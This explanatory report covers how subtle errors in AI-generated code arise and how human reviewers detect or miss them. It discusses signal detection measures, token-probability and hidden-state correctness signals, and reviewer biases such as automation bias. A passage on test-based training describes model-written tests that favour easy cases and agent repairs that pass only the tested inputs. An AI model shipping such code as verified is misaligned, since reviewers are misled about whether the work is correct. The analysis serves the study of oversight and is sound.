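# Detecting subtle errors in plausible-looking generated code

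## What a subtle error is and how its detection is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code. A programmer describes a task in English or types the first line of a function, and the model writes the code. Coding agents can also change many files across a project and run the results. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 poll by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to. More developers distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%).

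To call code wrong, we need some idea of what it should do, which programmers call the specification. The specification may be a long document, one sentence in a prompt, or an unwritten understanding. A test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the output with the one the specification requires, so a hundred passing tests show only that the code is right on those hundred inputs.

Code review is meant to catch some of the errors that tests miss. Before a change goes into a shared codebase, its author submits it as a pull request, which shows the new and deleted lines. A colleague reads it, comments, and either approves it or asks for changes. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes code review as mostly subjective human evaluation. Projects commonly run their tests on a pull request automatically, so the code has often passed them all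 by the time a reviewer opens it.

### Code that runs and is wrong

A subtle error gives a wrong result on some inputs or in some conditions, in code that otherwise looks like competent work. In a review of 126 studies, Gao and colleagues separate syntax bugs from semantic and logic bugs, where the code compiles and runs as normal but its behaviour departs from the requirements. Subtle errors belong with the semantic and logic bugs. Syntax bugs are easier to detect because they stop the program. For example, the review reprints a function by OpenAI's GPT-4 with an unclosed bracket, and Python reports the bracket and runs nothing.

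Suppose a website spreads a list over several pages, and the specification asks for the smallest number of pages that holds `n` items at `size` items a page. A model writes:

```python
def page_count(n, size):
    return n // size + 1
```

The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder. For 25 items at 10 a page, `25 // 10` is 2, and the function adds 1 for the five items left over, correctly returning 3. For 30 items it returns 4, and the fourth page is empty. For 0 items it returns 1 instead of 0. The function is wrong only when `n` is a multiple of the page size, including zero. The formula `(n + size - 1) // size` is right in every case.

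The faulty line is easy to believe because dividing, then adding a page for the leftovers, works whenever there are leftovers. Tests that include no multiple of 10 will pass. Whether the result for 0 items is an error depends on the specification. If a site shows an empty list as one blank page, 1 is the right answer for 0 items, and the line is wrong only for 10, 20, 30 and so on. Zero is an edge case, an unusual but valid input that needs its own handling, and edge cases are easy to leave out of a specification.

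*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a wrong internal state an error, its cause a fault, and the wrong service that reaches the user a failure. A fault is dormant until it causes an error, so the `+ 1` is dormant at 25 items and active at 30. The paper also counts some cases as failures even though the system meets its specification, because the specification described the system's purpose badly. Writers on generated code use "error" or "bug" for the fault itself, and "subtle error" follows that usage.

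Some errors are hard to classify as subtle or obvious. Gao and colleagues reprint a function by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, that should report whether the keys of a dictionary (a table of names and values) are all lower-case or all upper-case strings. The function applies a string operation to the first key without checking that it is a string, so it works on text keys but crashes if the first key is an integer. The crash is obvious when it happens, but until someone supplies such a dictionary, a reader has the same task as in the page-count example.

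### Planted errors and natural errors

To measure how well people find faults, an experimenter has to know where the faults are, and the direct way is to plant them (some papers say "seed" or "inject"). For example, putting `n // size + 1` into the correct page-count function gives a second function that differs from the first in one line. The experimenter can then show every reader the same error in the same place, with the correct version as a control. The experimenter can also tell half the readers that a person wrote the code and the other half that a model did, so that any difference in what they find is due to what they were told or to chance. Planted errors can't be used to measure how often models make such mistakes, because the experimenter chose how many to plant, and they may not resemble the mistakes models make.

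A natural error is one that the model made itself while trying to do the task. Researchers collect natural errors by giving a model many tasks and keeping the answers that fail. They can use these errors to measure how often a model errs and on what, and whether readers catch the faults that they will meet in practice. The weakness of this method is that the answer key is uncertain. If a fault is subtle enough to get past the tests, the code is marked correct, and a reader who spots the fault is scored as raising a false alarm. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, had incorrect test cases, thin test coverage and some wrong reference solutions.

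Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, built both kinds into one system for an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. Students wrote prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote code from them, and the system ran the code against hidden tests. Code that failed went to the student unchanged, as a natural error. Code that passed went back to the same model with an instruction to add a realistic bug. The model returned five variants, and the student saw the first that compiled and failed the tests, or the original correct code if none did. The planted faults were small:

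- a loop that starts at `size` instead of `size - 1`
- a search that returns `i + 1` instead of `i`
- a comparison turned the wrong way round, so that a sort pushes elements in the wrong order

The natural errors were larger than the planted ones. Among students who edited the code by hand after their first faulty program, the median edit was 4 characters for a planted fault and 24 for a natural one. Pădurean and colleagues rightly do not treat their data as a comparison of difficulty. A planted fault was added only after the model had produced a correct program, so the student's prompt was already good enough. Many natural errors began with a prompt that described the task badly, so repairing them might mean rethinking the whole function. A detection rate for planted errors therefore need not apply to natural ones, even with the same model and the same students.

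### Noticing, locating, repairing, refusing

"Participants found 60% of the bugs" can mean that they noticed something was wrong, located the fault, repaired it, or rejected the code. Any of these can happen without the others.

In the page-count example, someone who tries 30 items and gets 4 pages has noticed a problem but may not know its cause. Someone who points to the `+ 1` has located it. The obvious repair, deleting the `+ 1`, corrects the results for 30 and 0 items but breaks the result for 25, because `25 // 10` is 2 and the last five items get no page. A reader who makes this repair has noticed and located the fault but still left the function wrong. It is arguably worse than before, because it now fails on every input that is not an exact multiple of the page size.

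Whether a reviewer refuses a change depends on more than whether they spotted a fault. Willison (2019) quotes Google's rule that reviewers should favour approving a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code, even if it has flaws. A chapter on Google's review tool, *Critique*, adds that reviewers might trust an author to deal with minor comments without another round of review. Rules like these allow a reviewer to spot a fault, comment on it and still approve the change. A study that counts only refusals would record that fault as missed.

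The opposite mistake is to count a rejection as a detection when the reviewer rejected the code for an unrelated reason. A reviewer who rejects `page_count` only for its terse variable names has not detected its error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) audits language models that check restaurant recommendations, some of which contain a planted error. It counts any rejection of a flawed recommendation as a hit, and separately records a "right-reason hit" when the rejection names the requirement that the recommendation violates. This measure would transfer to code review with little change.

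A study's setting also limits which outcomes it can measure. In the Auckland course, students could run the code and see a failing test, and the instructions had warned them to expect mistakes, so they mostly didn't have to notice errors on their own. The data therefore measure repair, and are little evidence of whether the same students would have questioned a plausible function that nobody had flagged.

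### Two meanings of "less scrutiny"

Even with the outcome fixed, an experimenter has to include correct code and count the objections to it, as well as measure the share of faults that readers find. Otherwise, a reader who objects to every function would find every fault and look the same as a good reader.

Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for measuring detection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who monitor AI systems for wrong outputs. Under this theory, a person reading code feels some degree of suspicion about each function. Faulty functions arouse more suspicion on average, but the ranges overlap because some correct code looks odd and some faulty code looks fine. The reader objects when suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. An objection to faulty code is a hit, and an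 objection to correct code is a false alarm.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas that matter here, with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, and smaller proportions give negative numbers. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the average suspicion that faulty code arouses and the average for correct code. When d′ is 0, the reader cannot tell faulty code from correct code. The second measure, c, is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The reader leans towards letting code through when c is positive and towards objecting when it is negative.

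Suppose a reader reviews 100 functions, 20 faulty and 80 correct, and objects to 12 of the faulty ones and 8 of the correct ones. H is 12/20, or 0.60, and F is 8/80, or 0.10. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, d′ is 1.53 and c is 0.51. The reader can tell faulty code from correct code moderately well and is somewhat reluctant to object.

Suppose something changes, say the code now arrives with a confident explanation, and the reader catches only 8 of the 20 faults. It is natural to say that the reader scrutinises the code less. But the false alarms could have gone either way:

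| Reader | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Right overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 12 | 8 | 84% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Needs more evidence to object | 8 | 3 | 85% | 1.53 | 1.02 |
| Discriminates less well | 8 | 18 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A reader may catch fewer faults because they have become worse at telling good code from bad, or because they can tell the difference as well as before but need more evidence before objecting, and so object less often. An experiment that used only faulty functions would show detection falling from 60% to 40% in both cases, so it could not distinguish between them. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because it rises by a point for the reader who now misses four more faults.

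The right remedy depends on why reviewers miss faults. If they have doubts but do not voice them, it may help to make objecting easier or to tell them how common faults are. If they cannot see the faults, they need help finding them, such as better tests or more time. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The cause is usually a change in bias, and the remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

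AI assistance can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of words, some of them with an AI recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed detectably between the groups, but people with recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. Knowing more about the task did not protect them from this shift. Because the tasks were word puzzles, the study shows only that the effect is possible, not its size or direction in code review.

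Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is free of bias only if both spreads of suspicion are bell-shaped and equally wide. They consider equal width the more doubtful assumption and note that yes-or-no answers alone cannot test it. A reader who catches all 20 faults has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the hits and to the false alarms and 1 to each total, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21. Small numbers are a problem even without perfect scores. In the worked case, raising the hits from 12 to 13 moves d′ from 1.53 to 1.67.

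Papers also differ in what they call a false positive. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats correct code as the positive class, so its "false positive" is a buggy program that the reviewer accepted, known in signal detection theory as a miss. Its "false negative" is a correct program that the reviewer rejected, known as a false alarm.

Neither d′ nor c depends on how common faults are, but the share of a reviewer's objections that are mistaken does. In the worked case, 8 of the 20 objections were mistaken. If the same reviewer read 100 functions of which only 5 were faulty, we would expect 3 hits and 9 or 10 false alarms, so about three in four objections would be mistaken.

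## How a language model produces code that reads well and is wrong

A language model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as `return`, `size` or `+`. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could write next, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

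The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a training procedure goes through a huge body of text, including a lot of public code, and adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The procedure never runs the code, so a line that gives wrong results counts as much as a line that gives right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that public repositories are known to contain buggy code.

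### What the text of code records

Almost every line of published Python shows how to indent, name a variable or lay out a loop, so a model trains on a great many examples of style. Published code contains much less evidence of whether it is correct on rare inputs. For example, `n // size + 1` gives the wrong page count when the number of items, `n`, is an exact multiple of the page size, and nothing in the text of the expression marks the error. A test, a comment or a later bug fix might reveal it, but most code doesn't come with one. A model can therefore write in good style well before it handles exact multiples reliably.

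Most published code works on most inputs, so the likely continuation is usually a good one. Errors arise when the likely code differs from the correct code. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) gives the example of summing the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. A faulty solution loops over positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, instead of 0, 2, 4 and so on. CodeLlama 7B, a small code model, assigned the faulty solution a higher probability than the correct one. Style may have outweighed the fault, since the faulty version is a conventional loop with a variable named `sum_of_odd_elements`, while the correct one is a dense single line.

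Familiarity also helps explain some successes. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 212 small changes that people had made to eight open-source C projects. Where the researchers could run a project's tests, 71.8% to 86.7% of the generated changes passed, depending on the model. They attributed many of the successes to the models repeating changes from their training data. The models were GPT-4o and two smaller ones, all well behind the current best.

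Generated code also tends to be short. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions from public repositories and had older models write each one again from only its description and first line. The human-written Python functions averaged 12.8 lines, and the models' versions averaged 6.6. Improta and colleagues think the missing lines are largely error handling, edge cases and input checks. That is plausible, but the descriptions and first lines often wouldn't have shown which checks the project needed.

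### Rewarding code that passes tests

After pretraining, developers now usually train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program runs tests on them, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely. The test results supply information that the pretraining text lacked about what the code does when it runs. Coding agents also run tests while they work, read the failures, edit the code and try again.

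Both methods are limited by the quality of the tests. If the tests for `page_count` miss the exact multiples, the faulty line and the correct formula earn the same reward, so training favours neither. Such gaps may be harder to fix if the agent writes its own tests. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) warns that tests written by a model can be wrong, favour easy cases or miss edge conditions. A model that overlooked exact multiples when it wrote the function may well overlook them again when it writes the tests.

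Tests also change which faults a reader encounters. Suppose a model writes 100 functions, of which 40 are faulty, and the available tests expose 30 of the 40. The developer discards those 30, leaving 70 functions, of which 10 are faulty. The share of faulty functions has fallen from 40% to 14%, but all 10 have faults that those tests cannot detect, compared with only a quarter of the faulty functions before testing.

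Now suppose a reader notices 80% of the faults that the tests would expose but only 30% of those the tests would miss, because readers and testers often forget the same inputs. (These percentages are invented.) Given all 100 functions, the reader finds 24 faults of the first kind and 3 of the second, a detection rate of 68%. Given only the 70 functions that passed, the same reader, working just as carefully, finds 3 of the 10 faults, or 30%, because the tests have already removed the easy ones.

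Agents usually repair failing code instead of discarding it, which can leave more faults. Suppose the agent edits the 30 functions that failed the tests until they pass, and 20 of the repairs are correct while 10 work only on the tested inputs. All 100 functions now pass, but 20 are faulty, including 10 whose faults the tests had already missed.

### Is faulty code still surprising?

Before language models wrote much code, researchers used simpler ones to look for bugs. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues studied 8,296 bug fixes in ten Java projects. Their model estimated each token's probability from how often short sequences of tokens appeared elsewhere in the project and in the same file. They then computed each line's entropy, the average of −log₂ *p* over its tokens, where *p* is a token's probability. One extra bit of entropy means the tokens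 are, on average, half as probable.

Ray and colleagues classed a line as faulty if a bug fix deleted it. In fixes that deleted at most two lines, the faulty lines had 1.67 to 1.80 bits more entropy than other lines, which makes their tokens slightly less than a third as probable. Over all fixes of up to 30 lines, the gap was 0.80 to 0.84 bits, perhaps because large fixes also delete ordinary lines near the fault. In Netty, a networking library, a programmer had called `setSuccess` where similar code called `trySuccess`. The correction cut the line's entropy from 5.96 bits to 1.34.

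The cue was useful but weak. Even in the smallest fixes, the two averages were only 0.56 standard deviations apart, so many faulty lines looked ordinary. In one of them, a programmer had copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line resembled code elsewhere in the project, and correcting it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits.

A subtle error in generated code is likely to resemble that copied line more than the Netty one. The generator picks tokens it rates as probable, so it will tend to rate its own faulty lines as probable too. Another model might still rate them as unlikely, so experiments are needed to test whether low probability still helps to reveal these errors.

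Improta and colleagues tested this with a separate statistical model for each author, human or machine, after replacing names with placeholders and controlling for length. Less predictable human code had slightly more defects, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. In Python, the relationship reversed for two of the three code generators, DeepSeek-Coder (−0.18) and Qwen2.5-Coder (−0.14), so their more predictable code tended to have more defects. However, the study counted warnings from an automatic checker as defects, and many of these concerned unused arguments and needless classes. The result shows that boilerplate can be both predictable and poor, but it is weak evidence about wrong outputs.

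Ribeiro and Devanbu used tests to decide which programs were correct. For each of several hundred tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems that call external libraries, they gave four small models one correct solution and three failed attempts by other language models. The solution with the highest average token probability was the correct one only 5% to 6% of the time, against 27.5% for a random choice. The probabilities may simply have been higher for machine-written text, since the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution and the faulty ones always came from language models. When each model instead ranked ten of its own attempts by probability, the ranking did about as well as chance on BigCodeBench. On HumanEval, it put a correct program first 80% of the time for one model, against 65% for chance, but did little for the other three.

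Automatic program repair, where a patch can pass every test and still be wrong, provides some evidence to the contrary. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) measured how much a patch changed the entropy that a language model assigned to the code. This measure was better than the leading tools built for the purpose at separating correct patches from wrong ones that passed the tests. Surprise can therefore still be informative after tests have removed the easy cases, though a reader can't take an unsurprising line as a sign that it is right.

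### What token probability can tell a reader

A token's probability estimates how likely that token is to come next in text of this kind, not how likely the code is to work. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) tested thousands of single lines completed by GPT-3.5. Among lines whose tokens had an average probability above 90%, only 52% passed the tests. Codex, an early OpenAI code model, was well calibrated at predicting the next token, but only in the sense that tokens given a probability of 90% matched the original text about 90% of the time.

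Multiplying the token probabilities together doesn't solve the problem, because the product is the chance of producing one exact line, and many other lines might be equally correct. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.12. It can be low just because `total` and `result` were equally good names for a variable.

Later work tests whether such scores can at least rank programs. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,055 Python contest problems. The length-adjusted probability of the whole program had an AUROC of only 0.58 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the five, and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which solved far fewer problems.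 Length-adjusted probability may become less useful as models improve, though five models are only weak evidence of this.

The least probable token was a better guide, at 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This makes sense because one wrong operator can break a program, and averaging hides it among dozens of safe tokens. *Code Is More Than Text* averages only the five most uncertain tokens for the same reason. With Qwen3-14B, this method scored 0.81 on introductory contest problems but only 0.57 on MBPP, a set of short basic tasks. Uncertainty in the comments did worse than chance, at 0.375. Some coding tools highlight uncertain tokens, and these results suggest that the highlighting will be much more useful for some tasks than others.

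Token probability is least helpful when the model has misread the task, because once a program takes the wrong approach, each later token can still be probable given the ones before it. *Code Is More Than Text* reports that Qwen3-14B's success rate on MBPP rose from 54% to 98% when the model received a correct outline of the solution. The outline contained much of the answer, but the increase suggests that many failures came from the plan rather than the coding.

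Comparing several attempts can expose a doubtful plan. Bouchard and colleagues had each model write ten more programs for the same problem, and a language model judged whether they would behave like the first. Agreement scored 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best result among these methods. Comparing attempts can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, because all the programs are then wrong in the same way.

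### Signals of correctness inside the model

For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The output probabilities come from the final layer, but the hidden states may hold information about correctness that the output doesn't show.

Ribeiro and Devanbu looked for an internal signal of correctness in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They fed each model a correct and a faulty program for the same task and subtracted one hidden state from the other. From many such pairs, they extracted the direction along which the differences varied most, then used separate tasks to choose the layer where it worked best. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. Using this score to choose among four programs for each BigCodeBench task gave the correct one 50% to 56% of the time, compared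 with at most 41% when the models were asked how confident they were.

Here too, the direction may partly separate reference solutions from machine-written ones. When the direction fitted on BigCodeBench was used to rank each model's own attempts, it put a correct program first slightly less often than chance for all four models. Directions fitted on other data did somewhat better, but few of the gains were statistically significant.

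In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences by making small edits to correct programs, such as changing `==` to `!=`, so that each pair differed only in the planted error. On BigCodeBench, the resulting direction separated these pairs accurately but did not carry over to ranking the benchmark's own candidate solutions. A detector fitted to planted errors may therefore fail on natural ones.

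Part of the internal signal seems to concern the task and not the code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied a simple classifier to the hidden state of a small Qwen model after the prompt but before the model had written anything. The classifier predicted whether the first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.88 on 444 contest problems, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. Since no code existed yet, the classifier must have picked up something like the difficulty of the problem for that model. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) found the same pattern with two larger models. Its predictors carried over from one benchmark to another largely by recognising problems on which the model tends to fail, and were poor at telling good from bad solutions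 to the same problem.

A warning that a problem is hard would still help a reviewer decide where to spend time, but it would not locate the fault. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports a best AUROC of 0.90 for whole programs. Given programs already known to be faulty, the best version ranked a faulty line among its top three candidates 81% of the time. Finding faulty lines was much harder when correct programs were mixed in with faulty ones, as they are in the code a reviewer receives.

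## Why fluent code lowers a reader's scrutiny

A human reviewer has the code, the test results and perhaps the model's explanation of the code, and all of these can look fine when the code is wrong. Reviewers seldom see the model's token probabilities or hidden states.

There are five common explanations for why good-looking code might get less scrutiny than it needs. Readers may recognise a familiar pattern and skip its details, or take ease of reading as a sign that the code is right. They may defer to the machine, or get used to finding nothing wrong. Polished code also lacks the clumsiness that used to signal a careless author. Researchers have tested the effect of familiar patterns directly on code. The evidence for the other explanations comes much more from outside programming, such as experiments on judging trivia, flying a simulator and searching X-ray images.

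### Familiar patterns

Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, gave students near or past the end of their second semester of programming a short Pascal program with one line missing, and asked them to fill in the blank without telling them what the program was for. The program reads numbers until it meets 99999, which marks the end of the input, and then prints the average of the numbers before it.

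Half the students got a conventional version. It starts the sum at 0, and an `if` statement keeps the end marker out of the sum and the count. The missing line is `Count := 0`, and 37 of 47 students got it right. The other version has no such `if`, so the loop adds 99999 to the sum and 1 to the count before it stops. The program makes up for this by starting the sum at −99999, which means that the count has to start at −1. Only 3 of 44 students got that right. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two programs, but its table and test statistic agree with these figures.)

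The response times are what we would expect if most students wrote the line that normally goes there and a few traced the loop. Students who got the odd version wrong took 2.4 minutes on average, about as long as students who got the conventional one right (2.3 minutes). Those who got the odd version right took 4.0 minutes, but there were only three of them.

Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, argued that expert programmers know a set of "plans" (standard fragments, such as a loop that keeps a running total) and conventions for combining them. A reader who spots part of a plan infers the rest. In their experiments, advanced programmers lost most of their advantage over novices when a program broke the conventions.

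The code in these experiments was correct but odd, and readers wrongly filled in the normal line. Generated code with subtle errors often looks normal but lacks something extra that the task needs, and the same habit of expecting the normal code would hide those errors. The line `n // size + 1` looks like part of a standard method for counting groups, so a reader who recognises the method may never try 30 items at 10 a page, for which it gives 4 pages instead of 3.

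In a 1991 series of experiments, Wiedenbeck studied beacons, lines that typically indicate what a program does, such as the swap of two elements in a sort. According to *Extended Online Appendix*, a table of research on how people understand programs, false beacons tended to mislead programmers about a program's function. Advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did, so experience may protect readers less than one would hope.

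Familiarity should also make some faults easier to find. The same table lists a 1990 debugging experiment by Davies, in which programmers with design experience found plan-related faults by using cues that highlighted the plans. Readers of generated code should therefore notice a line that clashes with the pattern around it but overlook a faulty line that fits, and language models mostly write lines that fit. This evidence does come from people reading code, but the programs were short, and the experiments mostly measured whether people understood them, not whether they could find faults.

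### Ease of reading

People treat how easily they take something in as a clue to whether it is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out from the background and some in colours that were harder to read. The colours were unrelated to whether the statements were true, but people judged the harder ones true about half the time, as if guessing, and the easier ones somewhat more often.

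Readers can also mistake ease of reading for understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as a sewing machine. People then explained step by step how a device works and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell because people discovered, while trying to explain, that they knew less than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who can follow every line of a function might likewise think they understand it until they have to say what it returns for an empty list.

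Comments make code easier to follow whether or not it is right, so they are a natural place to look for this effect. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, cite earlier work in which even poor comments made people feel they understood the code better. In their own experiment, 173 programmers each spent up to ten minutes on a JavaScript problem, then saw a GPT-4 solution labelled as AI-generated and could take as much of it as they liked. Only some participants received a version with comments.

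Li and colleagues measured adoption by how closely the programmers' final code resembled the model's. The programmers adopted more of the model's code when it had comments (a coefficient of 0.336 on a combined similarity score, p = 0.027). The similarity measures ignored comments, so copied comments can't explain the difference. The effect was about the same at every level of expertise.

All the solutions in this experiment were correct, so the programmers who took more of the code chose well. Comments may also have helped them understand it, as Li and colleagues suggest for novices. The experiment shows that presentation affects how much generated code people use, but it can't show that comments make people miss errors.

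In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged both correct and incorrect assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line stating something that should be true when the program reaches it, such as "the list is now sorted". The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. If every mistake about a correct assertion was to call it incorrect, the hit rate is 0.49 and the false-alarm rate is 0.26. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, which is poor discrimination, and a c of about 0.3, which is a lean towards accepting.

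Some of the assertions came with explanations in English. Low-quality explanations reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 42%, which would lower a reader's accuracy from 60% to about 47%, and they also raised confidence. This is the best evidence here that readable text can make a programmer both more confident and less accurate. However, assertions are single statements about code, and a reader may treat a whole function differently.

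In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the ChatGPT of the time. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers, though that rate is a poor guide to current models. Twelve programmers then compared some of these answers with ones that people had written. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, citing how thorough and well phrased they were, and overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

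The two results together do not show that good phrasing hid the errors. The participants praised the phrasing when explaining what they preferred, and the study did not compare the same error in a well-phrased and a badly phrased answer. Some of the errors may have been hard to spot however they were phrased. Isolating the effect of fluency would require keeping the fault the same and varying only how well the code around it reads, which none of these studies did.

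### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students operate a simple flight simulator while watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed the advice 65% of the time.

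For code, this predicts that a reviewer may accept a wrong line because the model wrote it, or overlook a missing check because the model left it out. The analogy is loose, because the students could read the right answer off a gauge, whereas a reviewer has to work out what the code does. A reviewer may therefore miss a fault because the task is hard, and trust may have little to do with it. The bias also depends on what the reader believes about machines. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) found that when reviewers think a model wrote the code, some expect fewer logical errors and others expect more.

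Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tested whether students accept bad suggestions while programming. They built a completion tool that offered one line of Java at a time, which students could accept by pressing Tab. Most of the lines were genuine suggestions from Google's Gemini 3. Occasionally, without warning, the tool offered a line that worked against the student's goal, such as `count--` where the counter had to increase. The analysis covered 55 students working on one problem for up to an hour.

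Students who pressed Tab to accept a larger share of suggestions also accepted a larger share of the bad ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Some correlation would appear even if students never read the suggestions. If one student accepted 80% at random and another accepted 20%, they would accept about 80% and 20% of the bad ones too. The correlation could therefore come entirely from differences in how readily students accept suggestions, which signal detection theory calls the criterion. Comparing how often each student accepted good and bad suggestions would separate this from their ability to tell good from bad.

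Hutchison and colleagues found weaker links with other habits. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer bad ones (−0.26). Those who ran their code more often accepted more bad ones, perhaps because they preferred to accept a line and then run the program to see if it worked. That can be reasonable if the tests are good. Students who accepted more bad lines did only slightly worse on the task (−0.17).

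Developers may pay little attention to AI suggestions. In *An Eye for AI*, Alakmeh, D'Angelo and Fritz (2026) used eye tracking to record where 35 professional and student developers looked while they programmed with an AI suggestion tool. The developers never looked at about half the suggestions. They looked at the rest for about 0.9 seconds on average and left over 75% of those unused.

Most of these suggestions did no harm, even if developers read them carelessly, because the developers did not use them. If they used under a quarter of the half they looked at, they used fewer than one suggestion in eight. The 0.9 seconds is also an average over everything they glanced at, including lines they could dismiss at once, so it doesn't show how long they spent on code they kept. Alakmeh and colleagues were studying interruptions to programmers' work, and their results show developers mostly ignoring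 the tool rather than trusting it blindly.

Reviewers might instead come to trust generated code gradually, after months of mostly good output. If that trust made them complacent, their comments might become vaguer. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for such changes in people's reviews of AI agents' work and found none. Comments are an indirect measure, though, because a reviewer who misses a fault leaves no comment about it.

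The claim that automation bias affects code review is still partly an extrapolation. People do accept wrong suggestions, but showing that the machine is the reason requires a comparison group that faces the same faults without the machine's help.

### Faults that rarely appear

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects, much as baggage screeners do. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They missed more because they had grown used to answering "no", not because the tools were harder to see.

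The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer, they missed 12%.

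*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers needed much more evidence before they reported one. Their criterion for reporting a target rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. This average is probably an overestimate, because small studies with large effects appeared more likely to be published.

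If the effect carries over to code, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. In fact, some drop is what we should expect from a perfectly rational reader. Let *p* be the share of functions that are faulty, and suppose that missing a fault is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm. At a distance *x* above the midpoint of the suspicion scale, faulty code is e^(d′x) times as likely as correct code to arouse that much suspicion. Objecting is worthwhile when *k* · *p* · e^(d′x) is greater than 1 − *p*, so the best criterion is

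c = ln[(1 − p) / (k · p)] / d′

The rarer the faults, the larger c becomes. Take the reader from the earlier worked example, whose d′ was 1.53:

| Faulty functions | Detection rate, k = 1 | Missed per 1,000 functions, k = 1 | Detection rate, k = 10 | Missed per 1,000 functions, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 44% | 111 | 91% | 17 |
| 1 in 20 | 12% | 44 | 64% | 18 |
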